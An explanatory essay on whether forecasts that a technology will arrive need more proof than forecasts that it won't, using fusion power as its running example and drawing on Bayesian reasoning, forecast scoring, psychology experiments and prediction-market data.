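# The uneven burden of proof in forecasting technological breakthroughs

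## What it means to carry the burden of proof in a forecast

In technology forecasting, the burden of proof is the evidence or argument that someone who makes a prediction must supply before other people should accept it or act on it. People dispute this burden because they may require more support for a prediction that a technology will exist by some date than for a prediction that it will not, or the reverse. Some demand extraordinary evidence from anyone who expects a breakthrough. Others find a confident forecast of a new machine more persuasive than a denial, and want doubters to explain what could stop it.

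Take nuclear fusion, the release of energy by joining light atomic nuclei. One person predicts that a fusion power station will have sold electricity to a public grid by the end of 2040. This is an arrival claim. Another person makes the matching non-arrival claim, that no fusion station will have done so by then. Exactly one of them will turn out to be right, so the two probabilities must sum to one:

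P(arrival by 2040) + P(non-arrival by 2040) = 1

A forecaster who gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving by a given date also gives it an 80% chance of not arriving by then, even if she doesn't say so. The two probabilities have to add up to 100% only if both claims concern the same technology, test and date. "A fusion station will sell power by 2040" and "fusion will never beat solar panels on price" sound like opposing claims, but both could be true.

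A doubter who declines to take a side is still bound by the rule. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, treat a negative attitude towards a claim as a positive attitude towards its negation, and hold that even settled neutrality needs support. Someone who gives fusion by 2040 a 50% chance needs grounds for choosing that figure over, say, 20%.

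### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

"Burden of proof" can refer to a claim's starting probability, a duty to give reasons in a debate, or the standard of evidence someone should want before acting. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much confusion.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay he wrote while co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky treats the burden of proof as a matter of starting probability. He gives the example of a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of start-ups, and the vast majority never become anything like Google, so her claim starts with a very low probability and she has to show what sets her firm apart. Forecasters call that starting probability the prior. The group of past cases behind it (here, start-ups) is the reference class, and the frequency of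 success within the group is the base rate. In an invented example for fusion, the reference class is 50 earlier energy technologies at a similar stage, 10 of which reached the market in the time allowed. The base rate is therefore 20%, which is a sensible prior for fusion. For advanced AI, one report Karnofsky draws on gave, as of 2021, a best guess of 8% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary enough that forecasters have to state their own.

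If the prior probability of arrival is 20%, the person who predicts arrival needs stronger evidence to make the case than the person who predicts non-arrival, but new evidence moves both probabilities by the same amount. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) make the strength of an argument depend on the prior and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a pilot reactor runs for a month without a fault, and such a run occurs in 60% of the cases where a commercial station follows in time and in 20% of the cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, which raises the odds on arrival from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The probability of non-arrival falls by the same 23 points, from 80% to about 57%. Aijaz and colleagues conclude more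 generally that when truth is the only aim, nobody can hold one side to a stricter standard than the other, because the case for a claim and the case against it are measured by the same quantity.

Courts separate the duty to give reasons from the duty to convince, and the two can fall on different parties over the same issue. Prakken and Sartor illustrate this with a murder trial in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The prosecution must bring evidence that the accused killed the victim and meant to. It does not have to anticipate every possible defence, so an accused who pleads self-defence must first bring some evidence of it. Lawyers call this the burden of production, and a small amount of evidence is enough to meet it. The prosecution then bears the burden of persuasion, which means convincing the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not in self-defence.

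Outside the courtroom, the duty to produce evidence mostly falls wherever it saves time. Aijaz and colleagues point out that someone who says dinosaurs are extinct doesn't have to defend the claim, while anyone who denies it owes an explanation. Both need to have evidence, but only the person denying the claim needs to produce it. Similarly, someone who says that no fusion station will open next week can reasonably wait for an objection before giving evidence.

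Two other conventions for assigning the burden of proof have less to recommend them, because neither tracks probability. One old rule places the burden on whoever asserts the affirmative. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) quotes a character in a dialogue by the philosopher George Berkeley who insists on this rule. The paper also cites experiments in which people tended to assign the burden to whoever started the argument. But a claim that a technology won't arrive can be phrased affirmatively, as in "The grid will stay free of fusion power until 2041," and who speaks first is an accident of the conversation.

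The remaining meaning concerns how much evidence a person needs before acting. Dare and Kingsbury imagine a handyman whose ladder is too short to reach the gutters and whose client offers him another. He should not climb it without good evidence that it is safe, since a fall would be much worse than a dirty gutter. He can refuse without believing that the ladder is unsafe. The evidence required depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and when the two are equally bad, neither choice needs more evidence than the other. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of a driver at a fork in the road, late for an appointment, who loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right.

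Courts set such standards openly. A civil claimant has to show that a disputed fact is more probable than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dare and Kingsbury argue that the presumption of innocence requires a court to act as if the accused were innocent without taking a position on whether he is, so it is a mistake to read it as a low prior for guilt. They cite a New Zealand judge who dismissed a charge of marijuana possession because the police search had been unreasonable, although a court concerned only with truth would have admitted the evidence. The judge said he would have dismissed the charge even if the evidence had proved the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

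The same forecast probability can be too low to justify one decision and high enough to justify another. If an electricity company and a safety regulator both put the chance of fusion power by 2040 at 20%, the company would be foolish to cancel its other power stations, but the regulator might sensibly start drafting rules for fusion plants.

People go wrong when they judge what is true by a standard meant for deciding how to act. Dare and Kingsbury's example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors attributed ulcers to excess acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, an Australian medical society rejected Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, one of only eight it rejected out of 67. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994, six years after a controlled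 trial had shown the bacterium's role. On Dare and Kingsbury's reading, the profession treated the acid theory as true until the evidence against it was overwhelming, and so put too heavy a burden on the rival theory. They chose this example with hindsight, and many surprising medical claims deserve skepticism. A low prior for the bacterial theory may have been reasonable in 1983, but it could not justify leaving that probability almost unchanged after the trial.

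### One forecast, one score

Once enough forecasts have resolved, anyone can check the numbers. The simplest check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) repeats the standard example that a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which she gives 30% occur. By the complement rule, if 30% of her arrival claims at that level come true, then 70% of the matching non-arrival claims come true.

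A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated, but it can have a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster cannot change her score by choosing whether to state the probability that a technology will arrive or the probability that it will not. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that a fusion power station will open by 2040, and therefore an 80% chance that none will. If one opens, the arrival forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the non-arrival forecast scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. If none opens, the scores are (0 − 0.2)² and (1 − 0.8)², which both equal 0.04.

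The score's inventor built this evenness into the original formula. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those from the one-sided version. Some forecasting sites still use his two-sided formula. In the worked example in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09 for each side, or 0.18 in total.

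Brier's paper also shows why a flat no can be a poor forecast. In his sample it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on the doubled scale. Saying "no rain" with complete certainty every time would be right on 7 occasions out of 10 but would score 0.60, which is worse. A sceptic who announces that one technology after another will certainly miss its date may likewise be right most of the time and still forecast badly.

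### "By 2040", "some day" and "never"

The discussion so far has assumed a deadline. Suppose instead that one forecast says a fusion station will someday sell electricity, and another says none ever will. A single such station would confirm the first and refute the second, but no number of years without one could refute the first or confirm the second. The same contrast appears in Karl Popper's work on what makes a theory testable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, failing to find unicorns in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere, and no number of white swans conclusively verifies that all swans are white, though one black swan shows the claim to be false.

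The probabilities that a technology will arrive "some day" and "never" sum to one, and evidence can change them, but they are separate from the probabilities that it will or won't arrive by a given date. A person can consistently give fusion power a 20% chance by 2040 and a 95% chance eventually. An argument that nothing in physics forbids a fusion power station is relevant mainly to the 95% estimate.

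A forecast that something will happen by a given date can be proved right early, but it can't be proved wrong until the date has passed. If a power station sells its first electricity in March 2033, those who predicted arrival by 2040 are proved right that month. If no station has done so by the end of 2040, those who predicted non-arrival are proved right only then. Question-setters build this into their rules. Good Judgment Open, for example, generally closes a question about whether an event will happen "before" a date as soon as the event occurs, but normally keeps a question about how things stand "as of" a date open until that date.

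The difference in timing can distort the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, start from a forecaster who values credit now above credit later. A high probability on an event that may happen early offers a chance of early credit, and a low one offers nothing until the deadline. For the Brier score they work out the report that serves such a forecaster best:

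G = (p + e·r) / (1 + e·r)

Here p is the probability she believes, e is the part of p that comes from the event happening early, and r measures her impatience, so early credit is worth 1 + r times as much to her as late credit. Suppose she believes 20%, half of it early, and values early credit one and a half times as much as late credit. Then e·r is 0.05, and her best report is 0.25/1.05, or about 24%. If she is not impatient, or sees no chance of the event happening early, her best report is the 20% she believes.

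Hoga and Lehmann then looked for the effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points soon after a question is settled. They compared 775 events with a fixed resolution date, such as elections, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. Of the events that forecasters had given a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date occurred, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen early. The gap remained when they balanced the two groups by topic and compared each of 202 forecasters' own predictions across the groups.

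It is less certain that impatience is the cause. Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, as their theory predicts. This is evidence against a simple preference for answering yes, but it does not rule out a general tendency to expect too much change too soon, which would produce the same pattern under either wording. Most of the forecasts covered less than a year, so the size of the effect over decades is unknown, although the theory implies that it should grow.

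Early verdicts also distort the forecasting record. Before its deadline, a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can close only as a yes. A tally of closed questions in 2033 will therefore include the events that happened early but leave out those that will not happen by 2040, making careful forecasters seem too cautious. Lehmann measured this effect on Metaculus, where only 35 of 2,018 settled events had deadlines still to come. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to count only questions whose deadlines have passed, which for fusion by 2040 means waiting until 2041.

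Impatience and early tallies can change what forecasters report and how good they look, but the probabilities of arrival and non-arrival must still add up to 100%. A forecaster who gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving also gives it an 80% chance of not arriving, and any evidence that changes one number changes the other. Since both numbers express the same forecast, it is unclear how one side could have more to prove.

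## Why a sign that appears usually proves more than a sign that is missing

Evidence that raises the probability that a technology will arrive lowers the probability that it won't by the same amount. But people who expect the technology can often point to something that exists, such as a working prototype, while people who doubt it often have to point to something missing, such as a prototype that nobody has built. A working prototype usually changes the probabilities more than the lack of one does.

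Missing evidence can support a conclusion, although logic textbooks treat reasoning from it as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which goes back to John Locke. A doctor who concludes that a drug is safe because no trial has found side effects is reasoning this way, and she may well be right. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that textbook examples such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" are weak rather than invalid, and that other arguments of the same form are good. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, set out a calculation for telling strong arguments of this kind from weak ones and ran two experiments on how people judge them.

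### The calculation

The calculation uses the prior, h, and two other numbers. The sensitivity, n, is the probability that the sign appears if the claim is true. The specificity, l, is the probability that the sign is absent if the claim is false. In the psychologists' example, the claim is that a drug is toxic, and the sign is a toxic effect in a test. In a forecasting example, the claim is that a technology will be on sale by a stated date, and the sign is a working prototype five years before that date.

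A prototype can turn up in two ways. Either the technology will arrive on time and has a prototype, which has probability nh, or it will miss its date and has a prototype anyway, which has probability (1 − l)(1 − h). The probability of arrival, given a prototype, is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(arrival | prototype) = nh / [nh + (1 − l)(1 − h)]

The same reasoning gives the probability of non-arrival when there is no prototype:

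P(non-arrival | no prototype) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

To compare the two, turn each into odds. A prototype puts the odds on arrival at nh to (1 − l)(1 − h), and the lack of one puts the odds on non-arrival at l(1 − h) to (1 − n)h. Cross-multiplying shows that the prototype makes arrival more probable than its absence makes non-arrival when

h²n(1 − n) > (1 − h)²l(1 − l)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the technologies that arrive on time have a prototype five years before the forecast date, and that 90% of those that miss the date have none. Take 100 technologies, half of which will arrive on time. A prototype exists for 30 of the 50 that will arrive on time and 5 of the 50 that won't. So 30 of the 35 technologies with a prototype arrive on time, or 86%, while 45 of the 65 without one miss the date, or 69%, which makes having a prototype stronger evidence of success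 than lacking one is of failure.

Now suppose that only one technology in ten arrives on time. Out of 1,000 technologies, a prototype exists for 60 of the 100 that will arrive on time and for 90 of the 900 that won't. A technology with a prototype therefore has only a 40% chance of arriving on time, while one without a prototype has a 95% chance of not arriving on time. If prototypes were equally common within each group but more than about 38% of technologies arrived on time, a prototype would predict arrival more reliably than its absence would predict non-arrival.

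A prototype is six times as probable if the technology will arrive as if it won't (0.6/0.1), while the lack of one is only 2.25 times as probable if the technology won't arrive as if it will (0.9/0.4). These ratios are the same whatever the prior. Someone who starts with a 10% prior for arrival and sees no prototype ends up 95% sure that the technology won't arrive, but she was 90% sure before she looked. Her confidence comes almost entirely from the base rate, not the missing prototype.

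A prototype's appearance proves more than its absence because it is rarer, but this difference does not favour either side in advance. In an example with a prior of 10%, a prototype appears 15% of the time and raises the probability of arrival by 30 points. The other 85% of the time, no prototype appears and the probability falls by about 5 points. On average, the rises and falls cancel out.

A sign that appears has a larger likelihood ratio than a sign that is missing whenever specificity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Hahn and colleagues report that Oaksford and Hahn argued that many clinical and psychological tests meet both conditions. Prototypes plausibly meet them too, because few technologies that fail ever get a working prototype, and many that succeed may not have had one five years before they went on sale. But this is a guess, and other signs behave differently.

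### How people judge the two kinds of argument

Oaksford and Hahn's original experiment used only two topics. People found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and whether an argument rested on one test or 50 also affected how convincing they found it. Hahn and colleagues then tried four new topics on 73 students and staff at Cardiff University: the privatisation of public transport, the dangers of clone technology, international environmental laws, and the roles of nature and nurture in language learning. In one dialogue, Adam is "fairly convinced" that privatisation is beneficial. Brenda tells him he can be certain, because she has read an interview in which members of a research body said so. In a matching dialogue, the argument is that privatisation is not beneficial. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10.

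Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a statistically significant difference of about a quarter of a point. The reliability of the source had an effect about nine times as large. Arguments from a reliable source, such as the research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaged 3.21. If arrival claims have a similar quarter-point advantage, a slightly more reliable source on the other side would offset it.

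These dialogues also differ a good deal from a technology forecast. Even the topic of clone technology concerned its dangers, not whether or when anything would arrive. The privatisation dialogues varied the conclusion (beneficial or not beneficial), so they did not directly compare a sign that someone had found with a sign that nobody had found.

For their second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, Hahn and colleagues varied the evidence and the conclusion separately. One topic was whether two countries had a secret treaty, judged from newspaper archives. The argument took four forms:

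- An article says that the treaty exists, so it exists.
- No article says that the treaty does not exist, so it exists.
- An article says that the treaty does not exist, so it does not.
- No article says that the treaty exists, so it does not.

All four have counterparts in technology forecasting. A doubter who cites a failed test or a cancelled programme is pointing to a sign that appeared, while an enthusiast who says nobody has shown the technology to be impossible relies on a missing one. Either side can therefore have the advantage of a sign that appears. Claims that a technology will arrive benefit from this advantage only to the extent that their supporters more often have something to show.

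The other topics were whether a library book was on the shelf, whether a train stopped at a station, and whether a hospital had carried out part of a routine procedure. In all four topics, people found missing evidence less convincing than a direct report of the fact. Beyond that, the form of the argument did not determine its strength. People rated the conclusion that a book was there 6.16 on average when the library catalogue did not list it as absent, but rated the conclusion that it was absent only 4.0 when the catalogue did not list it as present. For trains and hospital notes the order was reversed, and for the treaty there was no significant difference.

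Hahn and colleagues use this result to answer a common objection to the ghost argument. Many philosophers say the argument shifts the burden of proof unfairly, because the believer demands a disproof instead of supplying a reason. The psychologists reply that these philosophers assume what they need to show. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a conclusion, so the objector has to explain why it is a bad one here. This is easy for ghosts, because people's methods for detecting them are poor and the prior probability that they exist is low.

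The same test applies to the enthusiast who says that nobody has shown fusion power by 2040 to be impossible. Even if fusion is going to miss that date, such a proof would probably not exist, because a project can run late for lack of money or a reliable component even when physics allows it to succeed. The lack of a proof is therefore only slight evidence that fusion power will arrive by 2040.

### When absence is strong evidence and when it is weak

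If a railway timetable lists every stop of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle and leaves out Hatfield, a passenger can be confident that the train does not stop there. Hahn and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The inference works because the timetable is complete, a property philosophers call epistemic closure, and completeness comes in degrees. In another of their examples, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". A colleague learns nothing about Smith from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but can conclude that he is coming if everyone has replied.

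The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence does not account for these differences. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the saying is false whenever someone has looked for a sign that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Not finding the sign is then more probable if the claim is false, so it lowers the probability of the claim, unless the searcher was already certain. The proof gives only the direction of the change, which may be very small.

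A missing sign can also provide no evidence at all. The absence of tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but Stephens adds a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally probable with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) makes the same point with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody will have seen the teapot whether or not it exists, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

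When projects are secret, hearing nothing about a prototype is weaker evidence against a breakthrough, but news of one is as strong evidence for it as before. In the earlier example, a prototype exists in 60% of the cases where the technology will arrive and in 10% of the cases where it won't. If outsiders hear of only one prototype in five, and there are no false reports, they get news of a prototype in 12% of the first group of cases and 2% of the second. Such news still favours arrival by a factor of six, but the lack of news favours non-arrival by a factor of only 98/88, or about 1.1, down from 2.25. Someone who starts from even odds and hears nothing should therefore raise the probability of non-arrival from 50% to 53%, compared with 69% if every prototype were made public.

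A missing sign also proves little early in a project, because the sign is not yet due. A fusion station that will open in 2039 need not be under construction in 2026. Suppose, though, that by the end of 2037 construction would be under way in 95% of the cases where a station opens by the end of 2040, and in 30% of the cases where none does. Construction would then favour arrival by a factor of 95/30, or about 3, and its absence would favour non-arrival by a factor of 70/5, or 14, so the missing sign would be much stronger evidence. A doubter's case may be weak in 2026 and nearly conclusive by the end of 2037 because construction has still not begun.

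Several missing signs can together outweigh one that appears. If three independent searches each find nothing, and each result favours non-arrival by a factor of 2.25, together they favour it by a factor of about 11, compared with six for one prototype. But real searches are seldom independent. Three fusion companies might all lack a working reactor because they are waiting for the same magnets, and counting that delay three times would exaggerate the case against them.

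*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents arguments from ignorance that are meant to be sound even when people would not know if the claim were true. Acquittal for lack of proof may be an example, since the verdict can be right even if the police would probably have found nothing against a guilty person. But an acquittal is a decision about how to act, not about what is true.

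### Weak arguments from people who should have better ones

An argument in favour of a claim can also omit a sign that readers would expect. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 Cardiff undergraduates to judge James, a fictional applicant for a mathematics degree. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, before and after reading a reference. When James's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", the ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher had first praised his skill with proofs and theories, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings further.

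Praise for James's punctuality counted against him, though on a simple reading of probability theory a point in his favour never should. Harris and colleagues explain this by what the teacher left out. A source's silence about a claim lowers the claim's probability whenever silence is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A teacher who knows that a pupil is good at mathematics, and wants him to get in, would surely mention it. The tutor might not know, so the tutor's silence is weaker evidence.

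The evidence for this account is decent but not overwhelming. Harris and colleagues asked the students how probable silence would be if James were a good mathematician, and if he were not. Of the 62 who had seen only the weak reference and answered, 58 gave figures that predict a lower rating of James, and none of the other four lowered their rating. But the 62 included the students who had read the tutor's reference, so most of those students should also have lowered their rating, at least slightly. The teacher's effect differed significantly from the tutor's only on a one-sided test.

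Suppose the head of a fusion company announces a new headquarters and a famous investor, but doesn't say that her reactor has produced more energy than it consumed. She would know if it had, and she would want people to hear about it. If she would mention such a result 90% of the time when she had it, and never claim it when she didn't, her silence is ten times as likely without the result as with it. The same silence from an outside enthusiast who repeats the announcement is not evidence of this kind, because he has no inside knowledge. The same inference applies to doubters. If a physicist has studied the reactor closely and complains only about the company's publicity, she has probably found no serious fault in the physics.

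Silence is also stronger evidence when the speaker is likely to know the answer and would face a penalty for lying. Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took the silence as evidence against the answer the politician would have preferred to give. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and when the question was asked in a parliament where lying was illegal rather than by a journalist in the street. By the same logic, if a company promises a reactor by 2035 in interviews but omits the date from a document where a false statement would bring a penalty, the omission is some evidence against the date. However, the study's model assumes that people stay silent because they don't know the answer or are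 reluctant to lie, and a company may also keep quiet to protect a trade secret.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of this work tests whether people find "this technology will arrive by 2040" more convincing than "it will not". No published experiment appears to have given one group a claim that a technology will arrive and another group the claim that it won't, with equally good evidence for each, and compared how strongly people believed them.

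The closest study of a technology is a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. They told 2,440 American adults that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than the nearer dates. This hints that a bold claim about arrival can persuade less than a modest one. But no group was told that the technology would not arrive, so the experiment cannot show whether claims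 of arrival or of non-arrival have the advantage.

Other research has varied the wording of claims, though not claims about the arrival of technologies. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) reports seven experiments in which people judged a forecast more accurate when its wording matched what happened. In one test case, a student gives either University A a 70% chance of winning a football match or University B a 30% chance, and B wins. The two forecasts are equivalent and have the same Brier score of 0.49, but only the second names the winner. The effect appeared even among people who had seen both versions and agreed that they meant the same thing. It doesn't generally favor forecasts that something will happen. If a technology misses its date, "an 80% chance that it won't arrive" should look more accurate than "a 20% chance that it will".

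The other result, which concerns belief before the outcome is known, does favour the affirmative. In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, participants rated the probability of various events and of their negations, averaging 0.52 for the events and 0.39 for the negations. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, but these averages add up to only 0.91, so people had given the negations too little probability, the events too little, or both. The gap between the two averages would not prove this by itself, since the events might have been more likely than not.

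## How vivid scenarios and question wording favour yes, and what pulls the other way

People tend to judge an event more probable when someone describes it in more detail, even if the details tell them nothing new. An arrival claim with a detailed story behind it can therefore have an advantage over a non-arrival claim without one. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this effect by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. On their account, the judged probability of a claim A against its rival B is

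P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here, s is a description's support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support.

Suppose that "a fusion station will sell power by 2040" has a support of 2 and "no fusion station will" has a support of 8 (the figures are invented). The judged probability of arrival is 2/10, or 20%. If someone then names three kinds of reactor that might succeed, and each has a support of 1, support for arrival rises to 3 and its judged probability to 3/11, or about 27%, although nobody has learned anything about reactors. If someone lists ways to fail instead, and support for non-arrival rises to 12, the judged probability of arrival falls to 2/14, or about 14%. With both lists, it is 3/15, or 20% again.

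Doctors make this mistake in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. One group gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other group's list named three more diagnoses, which the first group's "none of the above" had covered. Those three and "none of the above" should therefore have totalled about 50%, but they came to 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

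In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

A question with only two possible answers gave a different result. In a group of 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So asking "Will fusion power arrive by 2040?" doesn't necessarily favour yes, but asking it after a list of promising reactors probably does.

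Asking the students for a number may have helped them be consistent. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) argues that anyone who has to divide a 100-point scale between two possibilities is likely to think about both. People who hear a prediction in conversation seldom divide a scale, and their sense of certainty may still favour the possibility the speaker mentioned.

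Karmarkar (2022) cites studies that found unpacking effects well outside hospitals, in judgements of financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. But when the listed examples are untypical, people may judge the detailed description less probable than the general one, so a list of unusual reactor designs might make fusion seem less likely.

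### Why arrival usually has the better story

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Explaining the imagined result did not add to the effect of imagining it.

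In the election experiment, picturing a candidate's win made students rate it as more likely, whichever candidate it was, so imagining an outcome does not in itself favour change. But the opening of a fusion station is easier to picture than "no station by 2040", because an opening has a place, a date and a crowd, while the alternative is 14 years in which something fails to happen.

A story can even make people commit the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

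Professional forecasters made the same error about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate more than tripled because the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension.

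The effect was smaller when the forecasters could easily think of the cause themselves. They put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the fall in consumption had already made people think of a price rise. If so, adding a plausible cause to a forecast raises its estimated probability most when the audience had not considered that cause, such as a new magnet that makes a small reactor possible.

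Success is also easier to tell as a story than failure, because a successful project follows one chain of steps while a project can fail in many ways. Suppose a fusion company must complete seven steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones are done. Each step sounds likely to someone hearing the plan, but the probability that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so failure is slightly more likely than success. A doubter who predicts that something will go wrong is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, but can't name a step that will probably fail.

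Doubters can use stories too. "A reactor accident will lead governments to ban fusion, and no station will open by 2040" may well sound more probable than "no station will open by 2040". Tversky and Kahneman note that a defence lawyer can create reasonable doubt with a plausible story about another killer. Claims that a technology will arrive have the advantage only because their supporters more often have a story to tell.

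### Learning from what is missing

People also find it hard to notice that a missing feature matters. In a classroom demonstration described in Tufts University's *Concepts*, students choose one of two number displays in each trial and learn at once whether they were right. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials when the correct display is the one with a certain feature, but almost nobody does so within 20 when it is the one without the feature. Sainsbury and Jenkins first described this difference, known as the feature-positive effect, in 1967.

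Cherubini (2013) reports a conjecture that the feature-positive effect developed because most features are absent most of the time, which makes their presence more informative. The effect misleads people when an absence is informative. For example, if no fusion station were under construction by late 2037, that would be useful evidence, but no news story would draw attention to it.

### What traders buy on Kalshi

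The experiments involved small groups and no money. Traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, risk money. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so a yes price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In each trade, a "taker" accepts an offer posted by a "maker". Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets and found that takers overbet yes in markets that mostly settle no.

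The pattern is strongest in markets about a single person or company, such as whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl or an executive will say a certain word on a call with investors. Takers bought yes in 60.2% of these trades, but only 30.9% of the markets settled yes. When Bartlett and O'Hara weighted these figures by the number of contracts, they got 60.9% and 32.5%. In markets on broader matters, such as inflation or share indices, takers bought yes in 53.2% of trades and 38.4% of markets settled yes.

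The prices are better evidence than these shares that takers made a mistake. If an event has a 31% chance, everyone could sensibly want a yes contract at 20 cents, so the shares alone do not prove a mistake. In the markets about one person or company, yes contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time, and yes was too expensive at every price level. The typical market of this kind overpriced yes by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in the broader markets, 1.1 in politics and 3.1 in entertainment.

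One of these markets was on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Takers paid an average of 29 cents for yes contracts, and he didn't go. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that some traders had found out that he went in 2017, 2019 and 2022. That was a good reason to think he might attend, and it would have been easier to look up than his plans to be elsewhere.

Other traders have not corrected the prices, even though betting against the mistake is profitable. Selling yes to every taker who wanted it in markets about a single person or company would have earned $9.91 million before fees. But the seller would have lost heavily whenever the buyers knew the event would happen. The bias grew from late 2024 as trading on Kalshi expanded.

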